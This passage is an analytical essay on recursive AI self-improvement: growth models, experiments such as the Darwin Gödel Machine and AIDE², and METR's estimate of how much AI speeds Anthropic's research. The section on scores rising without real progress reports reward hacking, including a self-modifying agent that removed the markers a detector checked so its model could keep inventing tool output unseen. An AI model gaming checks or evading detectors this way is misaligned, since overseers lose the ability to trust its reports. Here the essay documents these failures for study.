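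Eth and Davidson treat the months needed to train each new generation as one of the two main obstacles to an explosion, along with limited compute for experiments. They think labs could find ways around the training delay, for example by making training faster. If software becomes twice as efficient, though, a lab can train an equally good model in half the time or a better one in the same time, but it can't get the full benefit of both.

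Suppose that each round in Solomonoff's example must last at least one month. The first five doublings still take just under four years, as before, and make computers 32 times as fast. The next doubling would otherwise take about three weeks, but now it takes a month, as does every later one. From then on, growth is exponential, at about 4,000-fold a year. If the minimum is six months, growth settles at fourfold a year instead. A longer minimum makes the final growth slower, but it is still exponential.

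The shape depends on the gain per round. If each round adds a fixed amount, a minimum generation time turns the curve into a straight line. If each round improves A by a fixed percentage, the result is an exponential. Ord finds the second case quite plausible, and expects an explosion of that kind to go through four phases:

- People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at human speed.
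- AI takes over more and more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so growth is faster than exponential.
- The rounds reach their minimum length, and growth is exponential again, but at machine speed.
- Capability approaches a ceiling, and the curve flattens out.

The second phase could be long or short. Suppose that each round doubles A, that the first takes a year, and that each later round is 10% shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. The rounds take a little over nine years to reach the minimum. Without a minimum, A would become infinite at the end of year ten. With the minimum, the system completes 33 rounds by then, and A is about 8.6 billion times its starting value. The minimum prevents the singularity, but most of what people fear about it could still happen.

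### Where the curve flattens

Only the last phase limits how far the loop can go, not just how fast. Ord lists several ceilings that a system might hit before it reaches the limits of intelligence itself, where discussions of an intelligence explosion often assume it would end. The best possible neural network may be far worse than the best possible algorithm, and the best silicon chip may be far below what physics allows. An explosion could also stall because of a weakness in the system that started it, so two explosions could end at different levels. The limits of intelligence itself would apply even to a perfect reasoner, which would still need experiments to learn about the world and couldn't predict every chaotic system.

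Training data may be another limit. Some knowledge has never been written down, and much of it depends on a particular place or job. Epoch AI suggests that most software progress may have come from better data. If so, AI researchers would have to keep finding or making better data as well as improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering pretraining text was probably a one-off gain, but that AI systems could help design new reinforcement learning tasks.

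Individual parts of the software also have limits, and some are close to them. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that run a model's calculations on a chip. If a kernel already uses half of what the chip can do, research can at most double its speed. Kernels are easy to test, so they are a natural early target for AI agents, which may improve them rapidly until no further gains are possible. Other algorithms have become more efficient by several orders of magnitude and may improve by as much again.

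## What curves have self-modifying programs actually followed?

In the late 1970s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began work on EURISKO, probably the best-known early program that rewrote its own methods. Its predecessor, AM, had used a fixed set of rules of thumb to rediscover ideas in elementary mathematics, but stopped making progress when it reached ideas its rules didn't suit. EURISKO could change its rules, including the rules for changing rules. It designed fleets that won a US war-game tournament in 1981 and again in 1982, although Lenat steered it throughout and gave himself about 60% of the credit.

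EURISKO rated a rule more highly if it had helped to create other valuable rules. One rule rose to the top by falsely adding its own name to the list of creators whenever another rule did well. Nobody recorded the gain from each round of changes, so there is no curve to examine.

The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, could rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite would leave it better off by its own measure of success. This requirement would prevent false improvements, but it is also why nobody has built a useful Gödel machine. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues prove that no general procedure can decide whether a rewrite is an improvement. Even the effect of giving a coding program a new testing tool depends on the model that uses it.

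Working systems test each change instead. A language model reads the program's code and the record of its failures, then proposes a rewrite. The system runs the rewritten program on a set of tests and keeps it if the score is high enough. The next round starts from one of the kept programs. Tan, Sun and colleagues surveyed 45 recent systems in *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) and found that 69% rely on tests that a computer can mark, for example by running code or checking answers against a key.

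### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with a simple coding agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. Only the scaffold around the model changed. In each round, the system picked an agent from an archive of all the earlier versions that still worked, and that agent rewrote its own code. The archive matters because a change that lowers the score can make a later improvement possible. The score dipped twice in this way along the line of versions that led to the best agent.

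The system ran for 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects, and for another 80 on Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages. The table compares its final scores with those of three restricted versions.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
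| Only the best agent so far makes changes | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row matters most for the growth curve because its improver stays fixed. That version still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, so most of the gain didn't depend on recursion. The other 11 points are some evidence that better coding agents also made better changes. The share of new agents that could still edit code also supports this, at 51% in the full system and 33% with the fixed improver.

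However, the comparison matched the number of rounds but not the spending. A full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, and a run with the fixed improver cost about $10,000. More money might not have helped the fixed improver much, since its gains tapered off early.

The improvements were mostly things a programmer might have added, such as editing a few lines instead of replacing a whole file, or making several attempts and having a second model choose between them. On SWE-bench, they also raised the score of a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19.0% to 59.5%. On Polyglot, the changes the system had found using OpenAI's o3-mini raised the same Claude model's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues count both results as evidence that the gains carry over between models, though the second seems weak.

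### Weco's AIDE²

The company Weco AI applied the same cycle to an agent that does AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its system, AIDE², which became public in July 2026. In an inner loop, a research agent gets a fixed amount of money to improve a piece of code, such as a program that trains a model. In an outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent and keeps a rewrite only if it improves results on data the research agent never sees.

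The outer loop ran for eight days without human help, proposed 99 rewrites, and kept seven. The average grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own research agent, the result of two years of human work, scored 0.749.

Many of the changes affected how the agent used its budget. The starting agent always worked on its best solution so far and reread its whole history at every step. The final agent divided its effort among five strategies and read a short summary of its history instead, which made its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter. It matched or beat the human-built agent on four benchmarks not used in the selection, but the version from round 47 did better than the final one on two of these, so the last two rewrites didn't help everywhere.

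The system accepted rewrites in rounds 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The first two took an average of three rounds each, and the other five about 16. Useful changes became rarer after the start but kept occurring.

Throughout this run, AIDE² used the same outer-loop agent, which people at Weco had built. Its products got better, but the agent improving them did not change, so any speedup in the run could not have come from a better improver.

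### Is the improved system a better improver?

In the survey *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) distinguish getting better at tasks from getting better at improving, as Yudkowsky does. They cite evidence that an agent's own score can poorly predict how good its descendants will be.

A direct test gives two improvers the same starting program and the same budget, and compares how far each one gets. Three teams published such tests in 2026:

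| System | Improvers compared | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGM-Hyperagents | Evolved and original | 50 rounds | Gains of 0.63 and 0 |
| MetaRSI-v1 | Revised and original | 1 round | Gains of 7.2 and 4.9 points |
| AIDE² | Self-improved and human-built | 50 rounds | Final grades of 0.780 and 0.782 |

The largest difference comes from *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine. In the earlier system, a fixed procedure determined what each agent worked on. The new system combines the improver and the task-solving agent in a single program and can rewrite both. It first ran for 100 rounds on two tasks, predicting which papers AI conferences would accept and writing reward functions to train a simulated robot. During those rounds, the improver added a log of every version's scores and a memory for lessons to its own code. One entry recorded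 that an over-corrected version was accepting 94% of papers.

The team then froze this improver and gave it a new job, building an agent that grades solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. In 50 rounds, it raised the score from 0 to 0.63, while the original improver typically made no progress. The gain was still 0.62 when the team transferred only the improver, without the agent it had built for the earlier jobs. Improvers from the older Darwin Gödel Machine produced no gain on the new job, even though they came from a version the team had adapted by hand to the earlier ones.

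This is good evidence that a system can learn to improve things in general. The size of the effect is less convincing, because the starting agent scored 0 for giving its answers in the wrong format, so an improver could get a large gain at once by fixing the format. The advantage also faded when the team let both improvers keep changing for 200 rounds. The evolved one reached 0.64 and the original 0.61, a difference that could easily be chance. The evolved improver seems to have had a head start but no lasting advantage in speed. Zhang and colleagues write that they have not established self-accelerating improvement.

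The system also started from a stronger grader, one that people had designed, and in 200 rounds raised its score only from 0.67 to 0.70.

Tan and colleagues' MetaRSI-v1 gives the clearest view of gains over successive rounds. The system can edit a model's training data, scaffold and weights, and after each round a higher layer revises the methods that choose and make those edits. The model being improved fills every role in the process, so no stronger model can help. The team ran the system twice on a small open model, once with the revisions and once without. Each run had five rounds with equal budgets. The table shows the average gain in percentage points on four coding, science and mathematics benchmarks.

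| Improver | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original throughout | 10.9 | 4.9 | 0.7 | 20.7 |
| Revised after each round | 10.9 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 26.2 |

In round 2, both improvers started from the same system, so the 2.3-point difference fairly measures how much better the revised one was. The equal budgets exclude the resources used to revise it, which the team counted separately. The system passed both tests, getting better at its tasks and at improving itself.

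Its gains nevertheless shrank. From round 2 onwards, each gain averaged about 52% of the previous one with the original improver and about 58% with revisions. If this continued, the totals would level off at about 21.5 and 28 points respectively. The gains roughly halve each round, much like the series 10, 5, 2.5, which satisfies Good's premises without an explosion. The better improver raised the projected ceiling by about a third and delayed the plateau by one round, but the curve kept the same shape.

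The percentage scale doesn't explain this slowdown. With revisions, average success rose from about 40% to 66%, still far from the maximum. The odds of success, the measure used above for the chess programs, improved by about 56% in the first round and about 6% in the fifth.

Six leading models showed the same pattern when they edited their own scaffolds. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, their average score started at 80.0% and rose by 7.3, 2.8 and then 1.2 points over three rounds. Between the first and second rounds, gains shrank by the smallest proportion for the two models with the lowest starting scores, so the slowdown depends partly on how much remains to fix.

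The AIDE² test compared the agent from round 47 with the human-built agent that had discovered it. Srikanth and colleagues call this an ignition test, because they think progress can accelerate only if the new agent is better at running the outer loop than the old one. Each agent ran the loop three times, and the final grades were nearly identical. The self-improved agent may have been faster, since it came close to its final level after about 20 rounds, compared with 40 for the other. But the runs varied too much for three of each to settle this, and the team calls the result inconclusive.

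### Changing the model underneath

Most of these gains came from scaffolds, and Ord expects scaffold changes to stop helping soon if the model stays the same. Training the model is the obvious way past that limit, but it has not yet produced a steeper curve in these experiments. MetaRSI-v1 gained 3.9 points when it used its whole budget to retrain its small model, and 6.6 when it used the whole budget on the scaffold.

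Training can also make performance decline. If each generation of models learns from the previous one's output, variety disappears and later models get worse, which researchers call model collapse. Zhang and colleagues cite work showing that even a small share of synthetic text in the training data can cause it. Tests that filter out bad data should help, which is one reason so many systems stay close to code and mathematics.

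AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses the company's Gemini models to improve programs. The models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the best versions become starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve made a kernel used to train Gemini itself 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

By Amdahl's law, that kernel must have taken up only about 5% of the training time, so even an instant version would have saved no more than that. The system did contribute to its own improvement, since its output was used in training its successor. But this was one gain in one round, and Google DeepMind described such gains as moderate and the feedback as taking months. It published no comparison showing whether the next Gemini found improvements faster, so the result can't show whether improvement was linear or exponential.

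### When the score rises without real progress

All of these systems keep changes that score well, including those that exploit a fault in the score. The Darwin Gödel Machine did this in a side experiment. Its language model sometimes wrote that it had run a tool when it hadn't, and even made up the output. Zhang and colleagues asked the system to stop this. To detect it, they had the program insert markers whenever a tool ran, and they treated any marker in the model's own text as a sign of faking.

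One agent reached a perfect score of 2.0 after only two rewrites. It had removed the markers the detector looked for, so the model could keep inventing results without being detected. Another agent partly solved the problem and scored 1.67. A curve of the best score would have shown the cheat as the system's greatest success. The team had already hidden the detector's code because cheating was more common when agents could see it.

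Hiding the answers is not enough to prevent cheating either. Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model with supervision from a weaker one, and removed every correct answer from their workspace. The agents could still submit predictions and see their scores as often as they liked, which made cheating worse. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten in hundreds of hours of work. On the mathematics and coding tasks, the agents found ways to score well without using the weaker model.

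AIDE² is a more encouraging case. Its designers gave the inner agent one score and used another to choose between agents. They then checked for cheating on a separate task, writing kernels, by testing whether a kernel that was fast on its own test also sped up the training of a real model. The share of cases in which the agent gamed the test fell from 55% to 32% during the run, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. These figures correspond to 21, 12 and 15 of only 38 cases, so the fall is more persuasive than the lead over the human-built agent. The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026) had reported a fall from 63% to 34% when Weco first announced the system.

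Part of the rise in AIDE²'s main grade may not reflect better research. The final agent included a fix for a faulty scoring script, which had failed every case in a task if any single case failed. Srikanth and colleagues rightly note that the system fixed the script instead of exploiting it. But the fix alone could have raised the grade, and the human-built agent presumably lacked it. The final agent also had a rule meant to avoid choosing lucky results, but the rule never changed a choice.

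Luck can also produce a rising curve, even when the scoring is sound. Suppose a system proposes 100 changes that do nothing and tests each resulting program on 200 tasks, with a 50% chance of solving each task. The scores will typically vary by about 3.5 points either way, and the luckiest program will score about 59%. If the system keeps the best result, it will report a gain of about nine points.

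A series of equally good programs would also seem to improve repeatedly if the test were noisy. If 100 of them took the test one after another, the first would set the initial record, and on average about four of the others would break the record at the time. AIDE² accepted seven of its 99 rewrites, and two other runs accepted two and four. The number of accepted rewrites is therefore weak evidence of steady progress. The results on the four separate benchmarks are much better evidence, because nobody used them to choose the winners.

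The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent improved less on the full Polyglot benchmark than on the 50 tasks that guided the search. Its score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on those tasks and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, a gain about two thirds as large.

### What checking costs as the gains shrink

Testing is often the most expensive part of the cycle. Testing one Darwin Gödel Machine agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, so testing 80 this way would have cost about $28,000, more than the entire run. The team saved money by giving each agent ten tasks first and dropping the agents that failed. In AIDE², too, testing a rewrite cost far more than proposing it, so Weco used a stronger model for the proposals than for the tests.

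Smaller gains take more tests to detect. If two agents each solve about half of their tasks, a gain of ten points stands out reasonably well from chance after about 200 tasks per agent. A gain of five points takes about 800 tasks, and a gain of one point takes about 20,000. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's cost per task, these tests would cost about $1,200, $4,700 and $117,000 per agent. Giving both agents the same tasks reduces these numbers, but halving the gain still quadruples them.

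This makes a flattening curve flatten further. MetaRSI-v1's gain in round 5 was about a fifth of its gain in round 2, so confirming it with the same confidence would take about 26 times as many tests. A system limited to a fixed number of tests must either try fewer changes or accept more false improvements. False improvements are especially harmful in a loop because every later version builds on them. Liu and colleagues list several methods that accept a change only when the statistical evidence is strong enough, but these methods reduce errors by requiring more evidence, which takes more tests.

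Testing an improver takes even more compute, because each measurement requires a full run of the loop. AIDE²'s ignition test used six runs of 50 rounds and could not tell which of the two improvers was better. Srikanth and colleagues considered the extra runs needed for a firm answer prohibitively expensive.

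## How much has AI already sped up the people who build it?

Weco could test its self-improved agent by rerunning the same loop with the old agent, but an AI company can't repeat a year of its work without AI. Estimates of how much AI has sped up the company therefore have to come from records, surveys and interviews. Uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies researchers' useful work. It is easily confused with the speed-up in overall progress, which is normally smaller because progress also depends on chips.

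### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR has made the closest study so far, examining Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and reporting on 5 November. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed roughly fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The team did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

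METR's main public measure was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval doesn't account for some of the analyst's choices. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other companies lowers the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case 1.9 could still be right for Anthropic. METR settled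 on "around twice", and would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then progress without AI would now run at 1.2 times the old pace, and AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

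Outsiders can't check that attribution. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. I would put much more weight on the 1.9 than on the 80%, because anyone can roughly compare the 1.9 with public benchmark scores.

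The removed evidence is mixed, but at least some of it suggested a faster pace than Anthropic had admitted. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The difference matters because Anthropic treats a doubling as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

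The doubling applies to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade. METR warns that progress on messier work may not have sped up as much, and Anthropic's models now score so highly on many of its benchmarks that further gains are hard to measure. The doubling also doesn't mean that AI runs the research. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's understanding that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

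### What Anthropic's own figures count

Before METR's visit, the main evidence from inside Anthropic was *When AI builds itself*. It reported that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Output per engineer had stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, but in the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

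The 80% figure is a poor measure of speed. The company would be producing five times as much code if engineers still wrote as much by hand as before and Claude added the rest, but the same amount if Claude only replaced their typing.

The eightfold figure is a better guide, but Anthropic calls it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. AI may use more lines than a person would to do the same job, and it also writes code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Without Claude, Anthropic would probably not have spent four years of an engineer's time on those errors, because the fixes, though useful, were worth less to the company than four years of other work.

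Code is also only part of research. In METR's *Notes*, a collection of its rougher work, Thomas Kwa argues that eight times the code implies an uplift of more than two for individual researchers. A simple version of the argument uses the Cobb-Douglas rule with equal weights for coding and everything else. If only coding gets faster, eight times the code then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the research.

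Kwa's conclusion depends on how much the extra lines contribute to research. Suppose AI uses 1.5 times as many lines for the same function, and half of the code does nothing for research. Useful code has then risen 2.7-fold, not eightfold, and the uplift is only about 1.6. I don't know whether those two discounts are right, but neither seems far-fetched. In another METR note, the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench.

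Some of Anthropic's other data avoid the problem because the goal was fixed in advance. The company asks each new Claude model to make a small training program run faster without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview managed about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. This is a large improvement in ability, but if a company's researchers spend a tenth of their time on such programs, the company gains little more from a 52-fold speed-up than from a tenfold one.

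Anthropic also tried to measure judgement. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for Mythos Preview. The rise is more informative than the 64% itself, because every model faced the same moments. Since Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong, the 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

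### When people feel faster than they are

One way to estimate the speedup is to ask researchers how much AI helps them. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic staff, the median answer was a fourfold uplift from Mythos Preview, though Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

An answer of four can mean several things. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, separates them:

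- Everyone at the company does everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings.
- The company has four times as many people of the same quality.
- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.

The first is worth much more than the second, since more people have to coordinate and some steps have to wait for others. The third can be true while the first is false, because people choose their tasks partly according to what AI is good at, and last week's work may include much that they would have skipped without it. Greenblatt's own guess in April, which he called low-confidence, was that AI had made Anthropic's staff about 1.55 times as fast in the first sense.

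METR (2026) also criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, its coarse questions and the way the company framed them. It added that its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers.

That research was a randomised trial in the first half of 2025. Experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks, with AI tools allowed on only some of them. METR reports that tasks took them 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it was making them faster. We can infer almost nothing from this about the tools of late 2026, which can do days of work alone, but it shows that skilled people can be wrong about whether AI helps them, let alone by how much.

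METR tried again from August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but by February 2026 it considered the data unreliable. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that more and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Suppose half of all developers are three times as fast with AI and the other half are 1.2 times as fast. If the first group stays away, the trial will measure a speedup of only 1.2 times. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who signed up. Some developers also now ran several agents at once, which made their time hard to measure. If someone supervises four agents on four tasks for an hour, it is unclear whether each task took an hour or fifteen minutes.

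A randomised trial is normally the best way to measure how much AI speeds people up, but it needs participants who are willing to work without AI. The people who gain most from AI are the most likely to refuse, so these trials become less reliable as AI improves.

### Working backwards from a doubling

Another approach is to start from the overall speed-up and estimate the uplift needed to produce it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) does this with METR's doubling. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the evidence that Anthropic removed.

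The first step is to work out how much software must have sped up for overall progress to double. The growth of training compute has not sped up, so software must account for the whole increase. If software normally supplies a share w of progress, it must improve 1 + 1/w times as fast. That is 2.5 times if the share is two thirds and 3 times if it is one half. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the doubling and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

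The second step is to convert the software speedup into a labour uplift. Under the Cobb-Douglas rule, with equal weights on labour and compute and no extra experimental compute, the labour uplift must be the square of the software speedup. A software speedup of 2 to 3 times therefore implies a labour uplift of about 4 to 9 times.

The last step accounts for easy ideas running out. Faster progress uses them up sooner, so an uplift that doubles the pace at first won't keep it doubled. Cotra thinks that after several months at the higher pace, the uplift may need to be about 10. She means this in the demanding sense, as if each researcher had ten working days for every day that passes.

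I think the argument is right that the uplift has to be larger than the speed-up it causes, but how much larger is much less certain. The table varies METR's result and the weight of labour in research, and keeps software's share at two thirds.

| Overall progress | Software progress | Uplift, labour's weight 0.7 | Weight 0.5 | Weight ⅓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times as fast | 1.6 times | 2.0 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
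| 2 times | 2.5 times | 3.7 | 6.3 | 16 |
| 2.8 times | 3.7 times | 6.5 | 14 | 51 |

In April, Greenblatt used a weight of 0.55, which means a doubling requires a 5.3-fold uplift. He considered weights of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of how the leading labs divide their spending implies a weight of a third. Greenblatt also helped Cotra with her modelling, so their similar results don't independently confirm each other. He estimated that the requirement in another public model, from the AI Futures Project, was about eightfold. Anthropic had claimed in April that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it then observed. If that meant ten times the fourfold figure from its survey, the company expected to need a 40-fold uplift, which Greenblatt found hard to believe.

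The Cobb-Douglas rule may be wrong. If labour and compute are poorer substitutes than it assumes, a 2.5-fold rise in software progress takes more labour, about 8 times as much with an elasticity of 0.83 and 11 times with 0.71. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, adding labour can't produce that rise, because it can't more than double progress. So if extra labour did double Anthropic's progress, compute can't be as strict a bottleneck as the more pessimistic estimates imply.

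However, AI can also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If Claude rewrites experiments to use half as many chips, the company can run twice as many, and the uplift needed for a doubling falls from 6.3 to 3.1. Anthropic's 52-fold result on a small training program suggests that some such savings are possible. Cotra's calculation would count these savings as extra labour.

Attributing part of the speedup to factors other than AI also lowers the estimated uplift. If those factors alone would have raised overall progress to 1.2 times its old pace, software would be improving 1.3 times as fast without AI. AI then has to raise this from 1.3 to 2.5, a factor of 1.9, which implies an uplift of about 3.7. This estimate uses METR's central figures and is slightly below Cotra's range.

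Allowing for the easy ideas being used up works in the opposite direction, and could be the largest adjustment. Suppose that software efficiency normally grows 2.5-fold a year, but has grown 2.5 times as fast as that for six months. Software is then twice as efficient as it would have been. If the returns to research, r, are 1 and there is no duplication of effort, research effort has to double again to keep up that pace, and the uplift has to rise from 6.3 to 25. If r is 3, the uplift only has to rise to about 10. Cotra's figure therefore fits fairly high returns to research, or a speed-up that began only recently.

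She finds some support in informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who now put their uplift at about 12. After the 2025 trial, I wouldn't rely on those reports. If the staff exaggerate as much as Greenblatt thought they did in April, a reported uplift of 12 would mean an actual uplift of about 5. But Greenblatt's April guess implies that AI was making overall progress only 18% faster, which now looks low. I think the uplift is most likely between 3 and 10, though it could well be lower or higher.

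### A jump, a steeper line or a curve

An uplift of any size could be a one-time gain that Anthropic already has, or it could be growing with each new model. Past progress on the capability index formed a nearly straight line when graphed, and it is useful to distinguish three patterns on that graph.

A jump happens when one model is much better than the trend and its successors improve at the old pace, so the trend line moves up but keeps its slope. A company might get this from a single unusually large training run. If AI or anything else makes the work permanently faster by a fixed factor, the line gets steeper once and then stays straight, which is still a one-off speed-up. Acceleration continues only if each model speeds up the work on the next by more than the last one did, in which case the line keeps getting steeper.

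For example, suppose an index used to rise by 10 points a year and rises by 19 over the following year, which is 1.9 times as fast. The table shows points gained since the start of that year. The jump adds 9 points after six months. In the last row, the pace starts at 10 points a year and climbs steadily, reaching 28 by the end of the first year.

| Pattern | 3 months | 9 months | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
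|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One jump | 2.5 | 16.5 | 19 | 24 | 29 |
| One change of slope | 4.8 | 14.3 | 19 | 28.5 | 38 |
| Continuing acceleration | 3.1 | 12.6 | 19 | 35.3 | 56 |

All three produce the same result after a year, so the figure of 1.9 can't distinguish them. Measurements taken during the year can help, but only if they are precise enough. The steeper line and the curve are never more than 2.3 points apart in that first year. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 on its public index, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, which is three times as wide as that maximum gap. Using a dozen models would reduce the uncertainty somewhat, but benchmarks on which the best models already score close to 100% would increase it again.

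A one-time jump is easier to rule out. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of Anthropic's public models can be read as a single step at Mythos, with no change of pace before or after it, but he argues that this reading fails once the graph includes the internal models that METR saw. METR dated each internal model by when most employees could use it, so even models that Anthropic never released appear on the timeline. I think he is probably right. METR also found that training compute did not grow faster, which makes one oversized model a less likely explanation.

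Mowshowitz also notes that the estimate has risen from about 1.7 in the documentation of an earlier Claude model to 1.9 with the latest internal models. This rise is small compared with the interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Continuing acceleration would produce a rising estimate, because each new model would lie further above the old trend, but a steeper straight line with some noise could produce this rise just as well.

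A steeper line also doesn't have to come from a feedback loop. The earlier break in the public index, which came with reasoning models, was about as large, and AI did very little of the research behind it. Anthropic's latest acceleration differs because METR judges that AI is now the main cause. METR bases this judgement on the interviews and the removed evidence, not on the shape of the graph.

Cotra's last step is further complicated if ideas keep getting harder to find, because keeping the pace doubled would then require an uplift that grows every month. Even a perfectly straight line after October 2025 would therefore not show that the uplift had stopped rising, since AI could be helping more and more while the growing difficulty of the work cancelled out the gain.

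Separating these cases would require tracking the uplift itself alongside the index. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI performs, how they oversee their agents, and how they allocate compute. The share of research performed by AI would measure automation rather than speed, but the comparison would be possible if a company published that share for every model, together with capability scores and dates of internal use. With the scores alone, separating the cases would take more time. In the example, the steeper line and the curve are almost seven points apart after eighteen months, or by April 2027 if counted from October 2025. That gap is about the width of the interval for one model.

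## How quickly could the gains accumulate?

If the faster pace lasts, the total gain over the next few years will depend largely on T, the time the next doubling of software efficiency takes, and on the growth exponent, p, which determines whether later doublings take more or less time.

### Ten doublings

Ten doublings multiply efficiency by 1,024. If the pace holds, they take 10T. In the growth equation, each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before, so with p = 1.1 each is about 7% shorter than the last. Adding up the ten times gives

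T × (1 − 2^(10(1−p))) / (1 − 2^(1−p))

which comes to about 7.5T. With p = 0.9, each doubling is about 7% longer than the last, and the total is about 13.9T.

| p | Each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings | If T = 3 months | If T = 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% longer | 75T | 225 months | 898 months |
| 0.9 | 7% longer | 13.9T | 42 months | 167 months |
| 1 | the same | 10T | 30 months | 120 months |
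| 1.1 | 7% shorter | 7.5T | 22 months | 90 months |
| 1.5 | 29% shorter | 3.3T | 10 months | 40 months |

A lab with p = 0.9 completes ten doublings of efficiency in three and a half years if the first takes three months. A lab with p = 1.1, whose growth is technically explosive, needs seven and a half years if its first doubling takes a year. The 1.1 lab catches up after eleven and a half years, when both have doubled their efficiency 21 times, a gain of about two-millionfold.

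An exponent further from 1 can matter more than the starting speed. Even the lab that needs a year for its first doubling finishes in 40 months if p = 1.5, while a lab that starts with a three-month doubling needs almost 19 years if p = 0.5.

Both starting speeds are realistic. The training compute needed to match GPT-2 has halved about every nine months. The newer estimate, a tenfold gain per year from all software improvements together, implies a doubling every 3.6 months. If software at Anthropic is now improving 2.5 times as fast as before, a nine-month doubling time has also fallen to 3.6 months.

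### A laboratory without human researchers

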